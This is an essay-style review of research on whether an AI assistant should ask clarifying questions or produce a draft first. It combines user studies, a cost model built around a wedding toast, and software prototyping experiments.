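Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, found that a language model can often learn more about people by questioning them than by having them write instructions. They judged each method by a weighted sum of the user's effort and the mismatch between the user's own judgements and the model's predictions of them, with a lower total being better. In the experiments, they gave every method the same five minutes and compared how well the model could then predict the user's judgements.

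The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others talked to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or made up examples for them to judge. For the articles only, two further groups labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

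The three interactive methods beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons of final scores, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every comparison, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than having people label existing examples. People generally found the interactive methods less mentally demanding than writing.

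This is evidence for asking, because five minutes of answering questions often gave the model more information than five minutes of unaided writing, and answering took no special skill. The result for articles also counts against any general claim that people reveal more by reacting to examples. Most adults have years of experience with what they like to read, so they can probably describe it well in general terms, and a question about their hobbies covers more of their interests than their opinion of one article.

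For email addresses, by contrast, only the examples that GPT-4 made up improved its predictions significantly over asking nothing. The written paragraphs made its predictions slightly worse, though this may have been noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu when they saw it. They seem to have described the addresses that came to mind rather than the rule they wanted. We would expect this pattern if people can answer general questions about familiar subjects but need examples for technical details they have never had to consider.

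Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model changed what people wanted, and found no sign that it did. People who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had written a paragraph said yes to each test case in similar proportions. This is only weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the two groups were different people. If the conversations pushed some towards yes and others towards no, the shifts would have cancelled out.

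The participants judged articles and addresses so that a model could predict their later judgements. None of them received a draft of something they had asked for, and they could not use any of the examples they judged. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning about someone, but a draft is also meant to give that person something to use.

Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could use an explicit measure of uncertainty to choose their questions, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) took a statistical approach like this. Later work also shows that asking has a limit, because everyone in the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues wanted help before answering at least one question.

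### Good and bad questions

People make mistakes even when the answer to a question is settled. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) gave each participant a product to find in an online shop. Participants read a description, which then disappeared, and answered questions about the product with "yes", "no" or "not sure". In one version of the experiment, 17.3% of answers were wrong and another 9.6% were "not sure", although 98% of participants said the questions were easy.

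In that version, the program replaced participants' wrong answers with the correct ones. Participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, taking about seven seconds each, and 84% found the program helpful. In another version, with different participants, the program used the answers they gave. These participants made fewer mistakes (12.2%), but they answered an average of 21 questions per product and only 66% found the program helpful. An assistant that asks first also has to rely on the user's answers, so a few wrong ones can undo much of the benefit of asking.

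The quality of the question also matters. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web, for example to learn about Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday there. Some saw no clarifying questions, while others saw questions that the experimenters had written to be good, middling or bad. A good one was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and a bad one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

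Participants rated their satisfaction out of five. The average was 3.33 with no questions, 3.65 in sessions with only good questions, and 3.00 in sessions with only bad ones. A bad question also seemed to have a lasting effect, since sessions in which a good question followed a bad one averaged 3.04, compared with 3.33 when a good question followed another good one. Zou, Sun and colleagues mark none of these differences as statistically significant, and individual ratings varied far more than the averages did, so these results are only suggestive.

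Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, also found that good questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction, while bad ones did harm. Middling questions, which are relevant but not very helpful, did harm too in their study, but in the Bellevue experiment sessions with only middling questions averaged 3.63, almost as high as those with good ones. The studies therefore disagree about a kind of question an assistant might often ask.

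Records from a working search engine seem to give more support for asking questions. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the clarification feature than in the search engine's sessions overall. But people chose whether to use the feature, and presumably did so more often when the question looked useful.

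In the Bellevue experiment, the questions appeared above the search results, so people could ignore a bad one and keep reading. This setup is closer to a draft followed by a question than to asking first. An assistant that replies with only a question makes the user deal with it before they get anything, so a bad question would probably annoy them more.

The experimenters also told the participants which Bellevue they were supposed to be visiting, and told the shoppers which product to look for. The two experiments therefore show how people handle questions when they already have an answer. They don't show what happens when someone is asked about a toast and hasn't yet thought about what it should be like.

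## When is a question worth its cost?

A clarifying question is worth asking when, on average, it saves the user more trouble than it causes. Decision theorists call the benefit of asking the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something before making it. When a user asks for a wedding toast, nearly all the trouble is lost time, so a simple calculation in minutes can show what the choice between drafting and asking depends on.

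### A model in minutes

Suppose the assistant can either write the toast straight away or first ask one question, such as whether it should be funny or solemn. The model has six quantities:

- p is the chance that the likeliest reading of the request is right.
- q is the time the user spends on answering the question.
- r is the time they spend on waiting for a draft and reading it.
- f is the time they spend on writing a correction.
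- u is the chance that they can't answer the question usefully.
- h is the harm that a wrong attempt does, converted into minutes.

If the assistant drafts first, the user always spends r reading the first draft. With probability 1 − p that draft is wrong, and the user also suffers the harm h, spends f writing a correction and spends r reading a second draft. The expected cost is r + (1 − p)(f + r + h).

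If the assistant asks first, the user spends q on the question and r on the draft that follows. A useful answer makes that draft right, but without one the assistant guesses as before, with the same risk of a repair. The expected cost is therefore q + r + u(1 − p)(f + r + h).

Both strategies include one reading of a draft, which cancels out. Drafting first is therefore cheaper when

(1 − u)(1 − p)(f + r + h) < q.

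The left side is the value of the information, and the right side is the burden of asking for it. Because the left side is a product, one small factor is enough to make a question worthless. For example, asking is pointless if the user can't answer or the assistant would have guessed correctly anyway.

For the toast, suppose answering takes half a minute (q = 0.5), a correction takes half a minute (f = 0.5), and waiting for and reading a draft takes two minutes (r = 2).

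| p | u | h | Value of the answer | Price of the question | Cheaper strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Ask first |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Draft first |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Draft first |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 | Ask first |

Asking is better if 70% of the people who type this request want a light toast, drafting is better if 90% do, and the two are equally good at 80%. In the third row, half the users haven't decided on a tone, which halves the value of the question and makes drafting better again. The last row might describe an assistant that emails the toast directly to the bride's mother, where a mistake means ten minutes of apologies. The assistant would then need to be 96% sure before drafting became the better choice.

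In the first three rows, the worse strategy wastes at most 15 seconds, so the choice hardly matters for a single toast if you consider only time. It matters more to someone who makes dozens of requests a day, and much more when drafts take longer to read or mistakes do real harm.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that useful answers are correct. In one version of Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's shopping experiment, however, about 12% of answers were wrong, and a wrong answer leads to a wrong draft. If everyone answers and w is the chance that an answer is wrong, the value of asking falls to (1 − p − w)(f + r + h). At p = 0.7, a 12% error rate cuts that value from 0.75 to 0.45 minutes, and drafting without asking then takes less time.

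It also assumes that one correction is enough. If each correction works only half the time, the user needs two on average, which doubles the time lost to a wrong guess. At p = 0.9, the value of asking then rises from 0.25 to 0.5 minutes, which equals the time the question takes. Users who have had to correct the same mistake three times are therefore right to want more questions.

Real requests usually have more than one gap. Suppose a request for a toast has three, and the assistant has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. It will guess all three correctly only 73% of the time. Asking about one gap raises that figure to 81% and saves about 12 seconds on average. Asking about all three at once saves about 40 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if the user can read and answer the questions in less time than that. But if the assistant has only a 50% chance of guessing one of the gaps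 correctly, asking about that gap alone saves a full minute. The decision to ask should depend on how much a particular answer would improve the draft, and the overall chance of a mistake is a poor guide to that.

The model counts a wrong draft as a pure loss, so it undervalues drafts for users who work out what they want by reacting to one. It also overvalues drafts in other cases by assuming that the user will notice a mistake. If someone reads out a draft containing an invented story about a month of home-made bread, their embarrassment in front of the guests should be included in h, even though the draft seemed fine when they received it.

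### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) considers how software should decide whether to help someone who hasn't asked, which is harder than deciding how to help someone who has. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether they wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

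Each option has one value if the person wants the calendar and another if they don't. The program weights the two by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest average. Horvitz puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves the numbers open. These are made up for illustration:

| | Wants the calendar | Doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
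| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Asking is the second-best outcome in both columns. It delays a service the user wants or interrupts a user who doesn't want one, but it is better than guessing wrong. With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the service is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and open the calendar when it is above 78%. If it couldn't ask, it should open the calendar only when the probability is above 56%.

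When somebody has asked for a toast, doing nothing no longer makes sense, so only the upper threshold, between asking and drafting, still applies. The 80% break-even point in the toast model is one such threshold.

Horvitz stressed that the thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one. On a large screen, the calendar covers less of what the person is reading, so the program can guess more often. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds. An AI assistant could do the same for users who would rather be asked questions, though few people would know what number to choose.

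LookOut could also make a vaguer guess, showing the whole week when it couldn't tell which day an email meant. Both this and the toast that avoids the sister's name follow Horvitz's principle of doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. Even a wrong guess by LookOut usually left the person close to the right place in the calendar, so it was easy to correct. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar, but didn't report comparing LookOut with and without the thresholds, so the paper gives stronger support for the reasoning than for the program.

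### Feedback before or after the results

Designers of search engines face a similar choice. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) modelled two kinds of search assistant in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*. A "Feedback First" assistant asks clarifying questions and then shows results. A "Feedback After" assistant shows results, asks for feedback and then shows more results.

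In both models the user submits Q queries, looks at A results at a time and gives F rounds of feedback per query. Each query costs C_q, each result C_a and each round of feedback C_f. The user wants to collect a given amount of useful material, the gain, as cheaply as possible:

- Feedback First: the gain is Q^(α + γF) × A^β, and the cost is Q × (C_q + F·C_f + A·C_a).
- Feedback After: the gain is Q^α × (1 + F)^γ × A^β, and the cost is Q × (C_q + F·C_f + (1 + F)·A·C_a).

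The exponents α and β set how quickly extra queries and extra results stop being useful, and γ, which differs between the models, measures how much the feedback helps. The main difference in cost is the (1 + F) in the second model, because someone who gives feedback afterwards has to look through a new set of results each time, just as someone who corrects a draft of a toast has to read a second draft.

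In both models, the user should give more feedback when writing a new query takes a lot of effort, and less when giving feedback does. Azzopardi and colleagues conclude that as feedback becomes more effective, an assistant that asks before showing results needs fewer questions, because one good answer fixes the query and a second question only adds work. When feedback comes after the results, more effective feedback justifies more rounds of it. Questions aren't worth asking if they barely improve the query or if the query was already good.

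The first model is of limited use here because it implies that questions cannot improve the result for a user who submits a single query. Questions raise the exponent on Q, but Q is 1 for that user, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The model suits long research sessions better than a single request, such as one for a toast. Azzopardi and colleagues describe their discussion as purely theoretical and leave others to estimate the costs and exponents.

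*Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) reports how long 81 online workers took to do parts of a search. On average, they took 29.3 seconds to write a query, 8.3 seconds to give feedback, 6.3 seconds to judge a search snippet and 17 seconds to judge a web page.

Judging by these times, half a minute is about right for a correction but may be too long for an answer. If answering a question about the toast took only 8.3 seconds, asking would save time until p reached about 94%, which would reverse the result in the second row of the table. However, the workers had a description of their topic in front of them and didn't have to decide what they wanted. A person who has to think about what their sister would find funny will take longer, and may have stepped away while waiting for the toast. Because the time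 depends so heavily on the question, drafting first by default is hardest to defend when people could answer without thinking.

Aliannejadi and colleagues then used the times in over 12 million simulated searches. To find five relevant pages, a simulated user needed 338 seconds without any feedback and 209 seconds with clarifying questions before the results. Asking clarifying questions after the results raised the time to 409 seconds. Suggested queries, which the user could pick from a list, took less time after the results (256 seconds) than before them (278 seconds).

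Asking first saved more time on larger tasks. It cut the time to find one relevant page only from 96 seconds to 89, but the time to find nine from 791 to 407. The benefit shrank when the researchers made queries quicker, because trying several queries, even poor ones, then became a good alternative to refining one. Both results fit the toast model, in which a question is worth more when a failed attempt wastes more. However, the simulated users picked suggested queries at random, and real people would presumably choose better, so the comparison may understate how well suggestions work.

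### Guessing aloud

In conversation, people often make a guess and ask about it at the same time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give the example of a person who begins an assembly instruction with "Okay now, the small blue cap we talked about before?" The speaker uses a rising tone to invite the listener to confirm or correct the description. If the listener confirms it, the speaker continues with the instruction.

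Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this habit by a principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined work, from the first attempt at saying something until they agree that the listener has understood. A carefully planned description needs less repair but takes more effort to produce. Sometimes planning can't help because the speaker doesn't know what the listener will accept, so the speaker tries a description and leaves the listener to fix it.

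In one experiment, eight pairs of students worked with the same 12 abstract figures, with a screen between the partners. One student described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. In the first round, the person describing used an average of 41 words per figure, and the listener accepted the opening description without further discussion only 18% of the time. By the sixth round, the average was 8 words and the acceptance rate was 84%. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end as "the ice skater".

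A draft with stated assumptions works much like the blue cap. The rise from 18% to 84% also suggests that p should increase as a conversation goes on, so an assistant that asked about the first toast may have good reason to guess at the second. But a wrong draft can waste minutes, compared with a few seconds for a wrong description of an ice skater.

The effort a repair takes also depends on the medium. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eleven costs of making oneself understood. The speaker bears the costs of planning and producing the words, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding them. Both bear the other seven: starting a conversation, delays, poor timing, changing speakers, showing things to each other, mistakes, and repairs. In the toast model, r covers the delay and the reading, f is a repair cost, and h is the cost of a mistake. For a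 question, q has to include planning and typing the answer, as well as changing speakers.

Changing speakers takes almost no effort face to face, but a lot by letter or email. Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more in each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. Typed chat falls somewhere in between, and is closer to email when the user sends a request and comes back an hour later. In that case, a question alone is a particularly poor use of the assistant's turn, and a draft that ends with the same question is better.

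A human speechwriter might spend an hour on a toast that the client rejects, so asking questions first can save both of them work. An AI assistant writes the toast in seconds, so almost all the remaining effort falls to the user. An assistant that follows the manners people learn from dealing with human professionals may therefore ask too many questions.

People may be less cooperative than the principle implies. Davies (2006) coded dialogues for speakers' effort and found more support for the idea that people minimise their own effort than for the idea that they minimise joint effort. If users behave this way, they will leave details out of a request even when one more sentence would have prevented a later correction. An assistant therefore can't take an omission as a sign that the user doesn't care about the missing detail.

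### When the drafts are the question

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under certain conditions the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. When those conditions hold, an assistant that offers several drafts doesn't have to choose between showing the drafts the user is most likely to want and showing drafts that test what it doesn't know about them.

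Suppose that 60% of users want a light toast and 40% want a solemn one, and that the assistant has three toasts it could show. The scores, again made up, are how much each kind of user would like each toast:

| | Wants light (60%) | Wants solemn (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light toast A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Light toast B | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Solemn toast | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

If the assistant shows the two toasts with the highest average scores, A and B, users who want a light toast choose A and the others settle for B. The average score is then 7.2. But the same pair works perfectly as a question, because anyone who picks B must have wanted a solemn toast. The assistant could then give those users the solemn toast, and everyone would end up with a toast they score 10.

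But the assistant could have shown A and the solemn toast from the start, since that pair also scores 10 on average. The proof generalises this step by taking any set of options and replacing each one with what the assistant would recommend if the user picked it. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, explain that the new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the original set's value as a question. So no set can be worth more as a question than the best recommendation set is worth as a recommendation. Using the best recommendation set as a question loses none of its value, because the assistant can always give the user the option they picked.

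The theorem assumes that the number of options is fixed, the assistant looks only one question ahead, and the user always picks the option they like best. If users sometimes pick at random, a slightly weaker version still holds. If they are more likely to confuse options they like about equally, the best recommendations are still nearly the best question. The theorem also assumes that users have settled preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, acknowledge that people often construct their preferences as they choose, but argue that a method for uncovering preferences is useful either way.

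When an assistant offers several drafts, they should differ in ways that matter to users, and each should be the one some users would like best. Three versions of the most likely toast give the user little to choose between and usually reveal little about the user. A solemn toast can be worth including even if most users would reject it, because some would prefer it. The assistant shouldn't include a deliberately bad draft just to provoke a reaction, since some set of good drafts would reveal at least as much.

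The theorem doesn't settle whether to offer several drafts at all, because it leaves out the time people spend reading them. It also doesn't compare offering a choice of drafts with asking an open question. In the toast model, two complete toasts would take four minutes to read, while drafting once takes 2.75 minutes on average at p = 0.7. Offering two short openings would take about 2.6 minutes on average, if users need half a minute to read them and choose, and 95% are happy with one or the other. An ordinary question about tone would take 2.5 minutes if everybody could answer it, but nearly 2.9 if half couldn't. Short openings are therefore most useful for people who can recognise the right tone but can't name it.

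### Estimating the chance of being right

To use any of these rules, an assistant needs an estimate of p. It has no survey of people who ask for toasts, but it can estimate p by considering what they might mean. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) turns this idea into a method called IntentSim.

The language model first writes a clarifying question about the user's request. It then answers the question ten times in the role of the user, with some randomness so the answers can vary. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the size of each group serves as the probability of that reading. For example, when a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the clarifying question is whether they mean awards won or nominations. In Zhang and Choi's illustration, 80% of the simulated users meant awards won.

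That 80% is an estimate of p, but IntentSim uses entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Entropy is zero if all the answers agree, 0.72 bits if they split 80–20 between two readings, and 1 bit if they split evenly. Higher entropy makes the case for asking stronger.

Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2. They measured how often it ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't, so a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63, which was often little better than chance. It still beat the three rival methods in four of the six combinations of task and model, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

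In the abstract of the 2023 version, Zhang and Choi claimed that IntentSim doubled the gains from random asking when it could ask about only 10% of requests. The 2025 abstract doesn't include that claim. In the 2025 results, random asking would capture about 10% of the improvement from asking every time, and IntentSim captured between 6% and 24%. It more than doubled the random figure in one of six combinations. These scores are a poor guide to current models, because GPT-3 and Llama 2 are long out of date and researchers have since tested agents that calculate the value of information before they ask.

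Another of Zhang and Choi's results is likely to last longer, because it concerns the requests as well as the models. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous and ordinary questions by 18 percentage points when every possible reading counted equally, but by only 10 points when the researchers weighted the readings by what people had probably meant. The gain was smaller because the model's first guess was often the common reading. A test that treats all readings as equally likely will therefore exaggerate the value of asking.

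Even after clarification, GPT-3 got 38% of the questions wrong in the weighted test. Some of its mistakes came from not knowing the answer, and asking the user can't fix that. An assistant that is unsure has to work out why, and ask only if it is unsure what the user wants rather than what the facts are.

Entropy also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. Simulated users might split evenly over whether the toast should say "bride" or use her name, but hardly anyone would send a draft back over it. Viappiani and Boutilier note that choosing questions by the value of the answer often works better than choosing them just to reduce uncertainty. For open-ended work, the assistant could show the simulated users a draft and count how many would accept it. Ten of them might describe ten different tones and still be content with the same toast. But the model generates these users, so if it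 wrongly predicts that everyone likes jokes about baking, all the simulated users will like them.

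## What did software projects learn from prototypes?

Software developers have also compared asking users what they want with building something first, and some counted the hours each approach took. Their version of a draft is the prototype, an early, incomplete version of a product built to learn something. Until recently, a prototype could take weeks to build, so a wrong one wasted far more time than the two minutes a user spends waiting for a drafted toast and reading it.

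### Knowing it when you see it

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system must do, writing it down and checking it with the people concerned. Developers call the first part elicitation. It is hard because users often can't describe their own tasks, leave out important information, or are unwilling to cooperate, as Dieste, Lopez and Ramos point out in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*.

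Developers traditionally settled the requirements before they designed, priced or programmed anything. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, lists the developments that upset this routine, including ready-made commercial software (COTS) and IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". For example, a hotel manager might ask for a booking screen with guests' names and dates, and notice only when looking at a mock-up that there is nowhere to record a late arrival.

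Clients also change their minds for reasons unrelated to prototypes. *Requirements change*, a section of a software engineering textbook, explains that large systems often address "wicked" problems, which nobody can define completely. The clients' understanding of such a problem keeps shifting while the developers work. An interview or prototype in the first month can't reveal a requirement that arises in the tenth. Most wedding toasts are simpler because the user can settle everything in an evening.

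### Seven teams build one product

In 1982, seven teams of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the same program by two different methods (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984, *Prototyping Versus Specifying*). The program had to estimate the cost of a software project using COCOMO, a set of formulas based on factors such as the project's size and the staff's experience.

Four teams used specifying, which meant writing a requirements specification and a design specification as well as the program. The other three used prototyping and had to build and try out a prototype by the middle of the ten weeks. Every team delivered a working program, a user manual and a maintenance manual. Boehm and his co-authors then tried the programs and scored each from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

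| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |

The prototyping teams put in about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams. Their programs were easier to use and to learn, while the specifying teams' programs did more and protected better against crashes and lost data. The scores for these four qualities add up to 18.17 for specifying and 18.23 for prototyping, so the prototyping teams reached almost the same total with little more than half the effort. The specifying teams' designs were more coherent and easier to fit together.

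They did so mainly by writing less code, since the two groups worked at similar speeds (6.3 lines an hour for prototyping and 5.8 for specifying). One likely explanation is that a feature takes only a sentence to add to a specification but takes work to add to a prototype, so a team that specifies may promise more than anyone needs. But the prototypes' lower score for functionality suggests that some of the missing code would have been useful.

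### How much can seven teams show?

The prototyping teams also had more experience. Their members had been programming for 53 months on average, compared with 36 for the specifying teams. They had used Pascal, the project's language, for 18 months, compared with 7. Some of the saving in hours may therefore be due to skill.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so even if the methods made no difference, every prototyping team would finish in fewer hours than every specifying team once in 35 tries. Teams using the same method can also differ widely. When Mathiassen and his co-authors repeated the exercise with two such teams, one wrote 9.3 lines an hour and the other 4.6, a far bigger gap than the one between the methods at UCLA.

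The differences in quality may partly reflect what each group had to hand in. *Science and Substance* (Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass, 1994) describes an experiment in which Weinberg and Schulman gave six programming teams six different goals. Each team did well on its own goal and badly on the other five. A team that has to show a working prototype in week five will probably think about what the screen looks like, while one that has to deliver a design document will probably think about structure.

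Fenton and colleagues also warn that results from small student projects may not carry over to large ones, where communication between team members matters more. This is a serious problem for anyone planning a large system, such as payroll, but less so for an AI assistant, because the requests it receives are usually closer in size to a student project.

The choice of product is a bigger limitation for a comparison with drafts and questions. Boehm had published the COCOMO formulas in a book in 1981, so no team had to find out what the program should calculate. They mostly had to decide how people would use it, and about 70% of the code went into the user interface. Mathiassen and colleagues think this favoured prototyping, since it is hard to judge an interface from a written description. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that trying something out improves the parts people see and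 touch, but it provides little evidence about discovering what a client wants in the first place.

### Choosing by the largest risk

Boehm and his co-authors concluded that most large projects, and many small ones, should mix the two methods. Boehm, in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, which appeared in 1988, gave a way to decide on the mix. The model divides a project into cycles, and each cycle has four steps:

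1. The team sets the objectives for this cycle and lists the alternatives and constraints.
2. It works out which uncertainties put the project at most risk, and decides how to resolve them.
3. It builds and checks something that deals with those risks, such as a prototype or a specification.
4. It plans the next cycle, and reviews the plan and the results before going on.

Once the team has dealt with the main risks, it finishes the project in the traditional order. Whether it should build a prototype or write a document depends on what is most likely to go badly wrong next. The team should build a booking screen if the greatest danger is that receptionists will find it confusing, but talk to the accountant if the greatest danger is that the hotel's accounting rules are unclear.

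An assistant could apply the same rule to the wedding toast. If the main risk is the wrong tone, a draft will expose it. If the main risk is that the toast will praise the happy marriage of the bride's parents, who have just separated, the assistant should ask about the family first. The rule is a rougher version of the calculation in minutes, because risk combines the chance of a mistake with the harm it does. The rule also considers whether a draft or a question would better remove the risk.

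Mathiassen and his co-authors tried out the spiral model at Aalborg University in Denmark in 1990. Five students, in teams of three and two, built the same COCOMO program. Their programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. Both groups at UCLA scored lower on all four measures.

That doesn't show that mixing is better. The Danish students averaged 743 hours per team, more than twice as long as the prototyping teams at UCLA. They also had better computers and fewer other courses, and helped to design the experiment. Apart from Seewaldt, who worked on both studies, the judges were different, and two of them had supervised the students. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the totals aren't comparable and rely on the pattern of scores instead. The mixed teams scored fairly evenly across the four qualities and did best on robustness,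 where the prototyping teams had been weakest. With two teams, this pattern suggests only that mixing can work.

The students' diaries are more informative about the rule of choosing by the largest risk. The model encouraged them to start early, to think about the design before building the final system, and to write code that they meant to throw away. But neither team calculated any risks. They relied on intuition and experience, and new risks kept appearing while they dealt with the old ones. Most of the difficulty remains under this rule, because somebody still has to guess which risk is largest.

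Mathiassen and his co-authors also give a reason for mixing analysis with experiment that doesn't depend on the scores. Under what they call the Principle of Limited Reduction, people who analyse a problem have to simplify it, which makes them less certain that their description matches the world, so they need to test it. Experiments then produce a lot of new information, which people need analysis to make sense of. A user who has reacted to four drafts of a toast might well benefit from a question such as "So you want it affectionate, but with no jokes about her?"

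### Reviews that favour interviews

Reviews of elicitation methods seem to support asking. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) found that interviews were among the most effective methods, especially structured ones, in which the interviewer prepares the questions. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The experience of the person asking made no clear difference.

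Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, searched 564 publications and found 30 usable studies, which covered 43 techniques. They could draw only 17 conclusions, and all of them concern four techniques:

- In an interview, the analyst asks questions.
- In laddering, the analyst arranges the person's answers into a hierarchy.
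- In sorting, the person puts items into groups.
- In protocol analysis, the person describes their thoughts while doing a task.

These reviews found that interviews work better than card sorting, but they did not compare interviews with prototypes, so they can't show which of those two is better. The nearest result is from Davis and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from "intermediate representations", usually diagrams or notes that the analyst makes along the way. That result may not apply to prototypes, because a diagram of what a client has just said is very different from a screen the client can try.

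The people in the studies also differed from someone who hasn't made up their mind. Several of the experiments came from marketing or from work on expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. Researchers building an expert system want to extract what a specialist already knows, and questions are a good way to do that. According to Dieste and colleagues, the people questioned were usually experienced. In one experiment where they weren't, the differences between techniques tended to disappear. A single experiment is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that questions work best when people already have the answers.

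The reviewers are cautious about their own conclusions. Few of the studies repeated one another exactly, so the reviewers couldn't pool the data and instead counted how many studies supported or contradicted each conclusion. Dieste and colleagues later added nine papers, but only three were good enough or similar enough to affect the results, and some of their new conclusions rest on two studies. The reviews give good reason to prefer an interview to card sorting, but no reason to prefer an interview to a draft.

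### A direct test of paper prototypes

Rueda, Panach and Distante (2020) tested prototypes against interviews in *Requirements Elicitation Methods based on Interviews in Comparison*. Over three years, 167 students at the University of Valencia worked in 30 teams to find out what a client wanted from a system for a hotel, an airline or a cruise company. Nine teams only interviewed the client. Eleven used Joint Application Design, in which each member has a role, such as leader or scribe. Ten used prototypes. They took notes and made sketches at the first meeting, then drew the screens on paper or with a graphics program and had the client correct them at later meetings.

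The teams with prototypes listed significantly more requirements than the others. However, the methods didn't differ significantly in quality or in completeness, the share of the client's actual requirements that a team found. Completeness averaged 65%. Teams with prototypes or assigned roles listed more items than the plain interviewers partly because they included things that weren't requirements.

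The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Rueda and colleagues found significant differences in three of 13 comparisons. They calculated that they would have needed 102 teams for adequate statistical power. The students also marked their own work against the official solution, although the instructors checked the results with them afterwards.

The client was an instructor with a list of requirements written in advance, so that every team would get the same answers. Such a client can't look at a sketch and realise they want something else. Neither could the user simulator that Dutta and colleagues gave a complete set of preferences. The experiment with the instructor therefore removed the main advantage a prototype is supposed to have, but the prototypes still did at least as well as plain interviews on completeness.

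They did worst on non-functional requirements, which concern properties such as speed or security rather than what the system does. That difference could be due to chance, but the prototyping teams at UCLA had also scored lower on robustness. A plausible cause of both results is that people comment on what is in front of them. Someone who reads a draft toast will object to a joke they dislike, but they may need a question about the audience to remind them that half the guests speak only Portuguese and that the speech needs pauses for an interpreter.

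### Prototypes to discard and prototypes to keep

Developers use a throwaway prototype to answer a question, then discard it and build the product from scratch. An evolutionary prototype is a basic version that they improve until it becomes the product.

Gordon and Bieman (1995), in *Rapid prototyping*, collected 39 case studies and found that most of the projects used prototyping successfully. That success rate is probably too high, since organisations have more reason to write up a project that went well. *Prototyping*, an article comparing small and large projects, reports that 22 of the 39 organisations mainly used evolutionary prototypes and eight mainly used throwaway ones. Kieback, Lichter and colleagues (1992), in *Prototyping in industrial software projects*, studied five projects that took between two and 240 person-years. They concluded that prototyping improves both the product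 and the process, particularly if the team uses an evolutionary strategy and everyone involved understands what a prototype can and can't do.

People often keep a prototype that its makers should have thrown away. EDP Analyzer's *Developing Systems by Prototyping* (1981) complained that, unlike in engineering, the first working version of a program often became the final one. A program written in a week to demonstrate a booking screen may have no backups and no protection against two people booking the same room, but the client sees that the screen works and wants to start using it.

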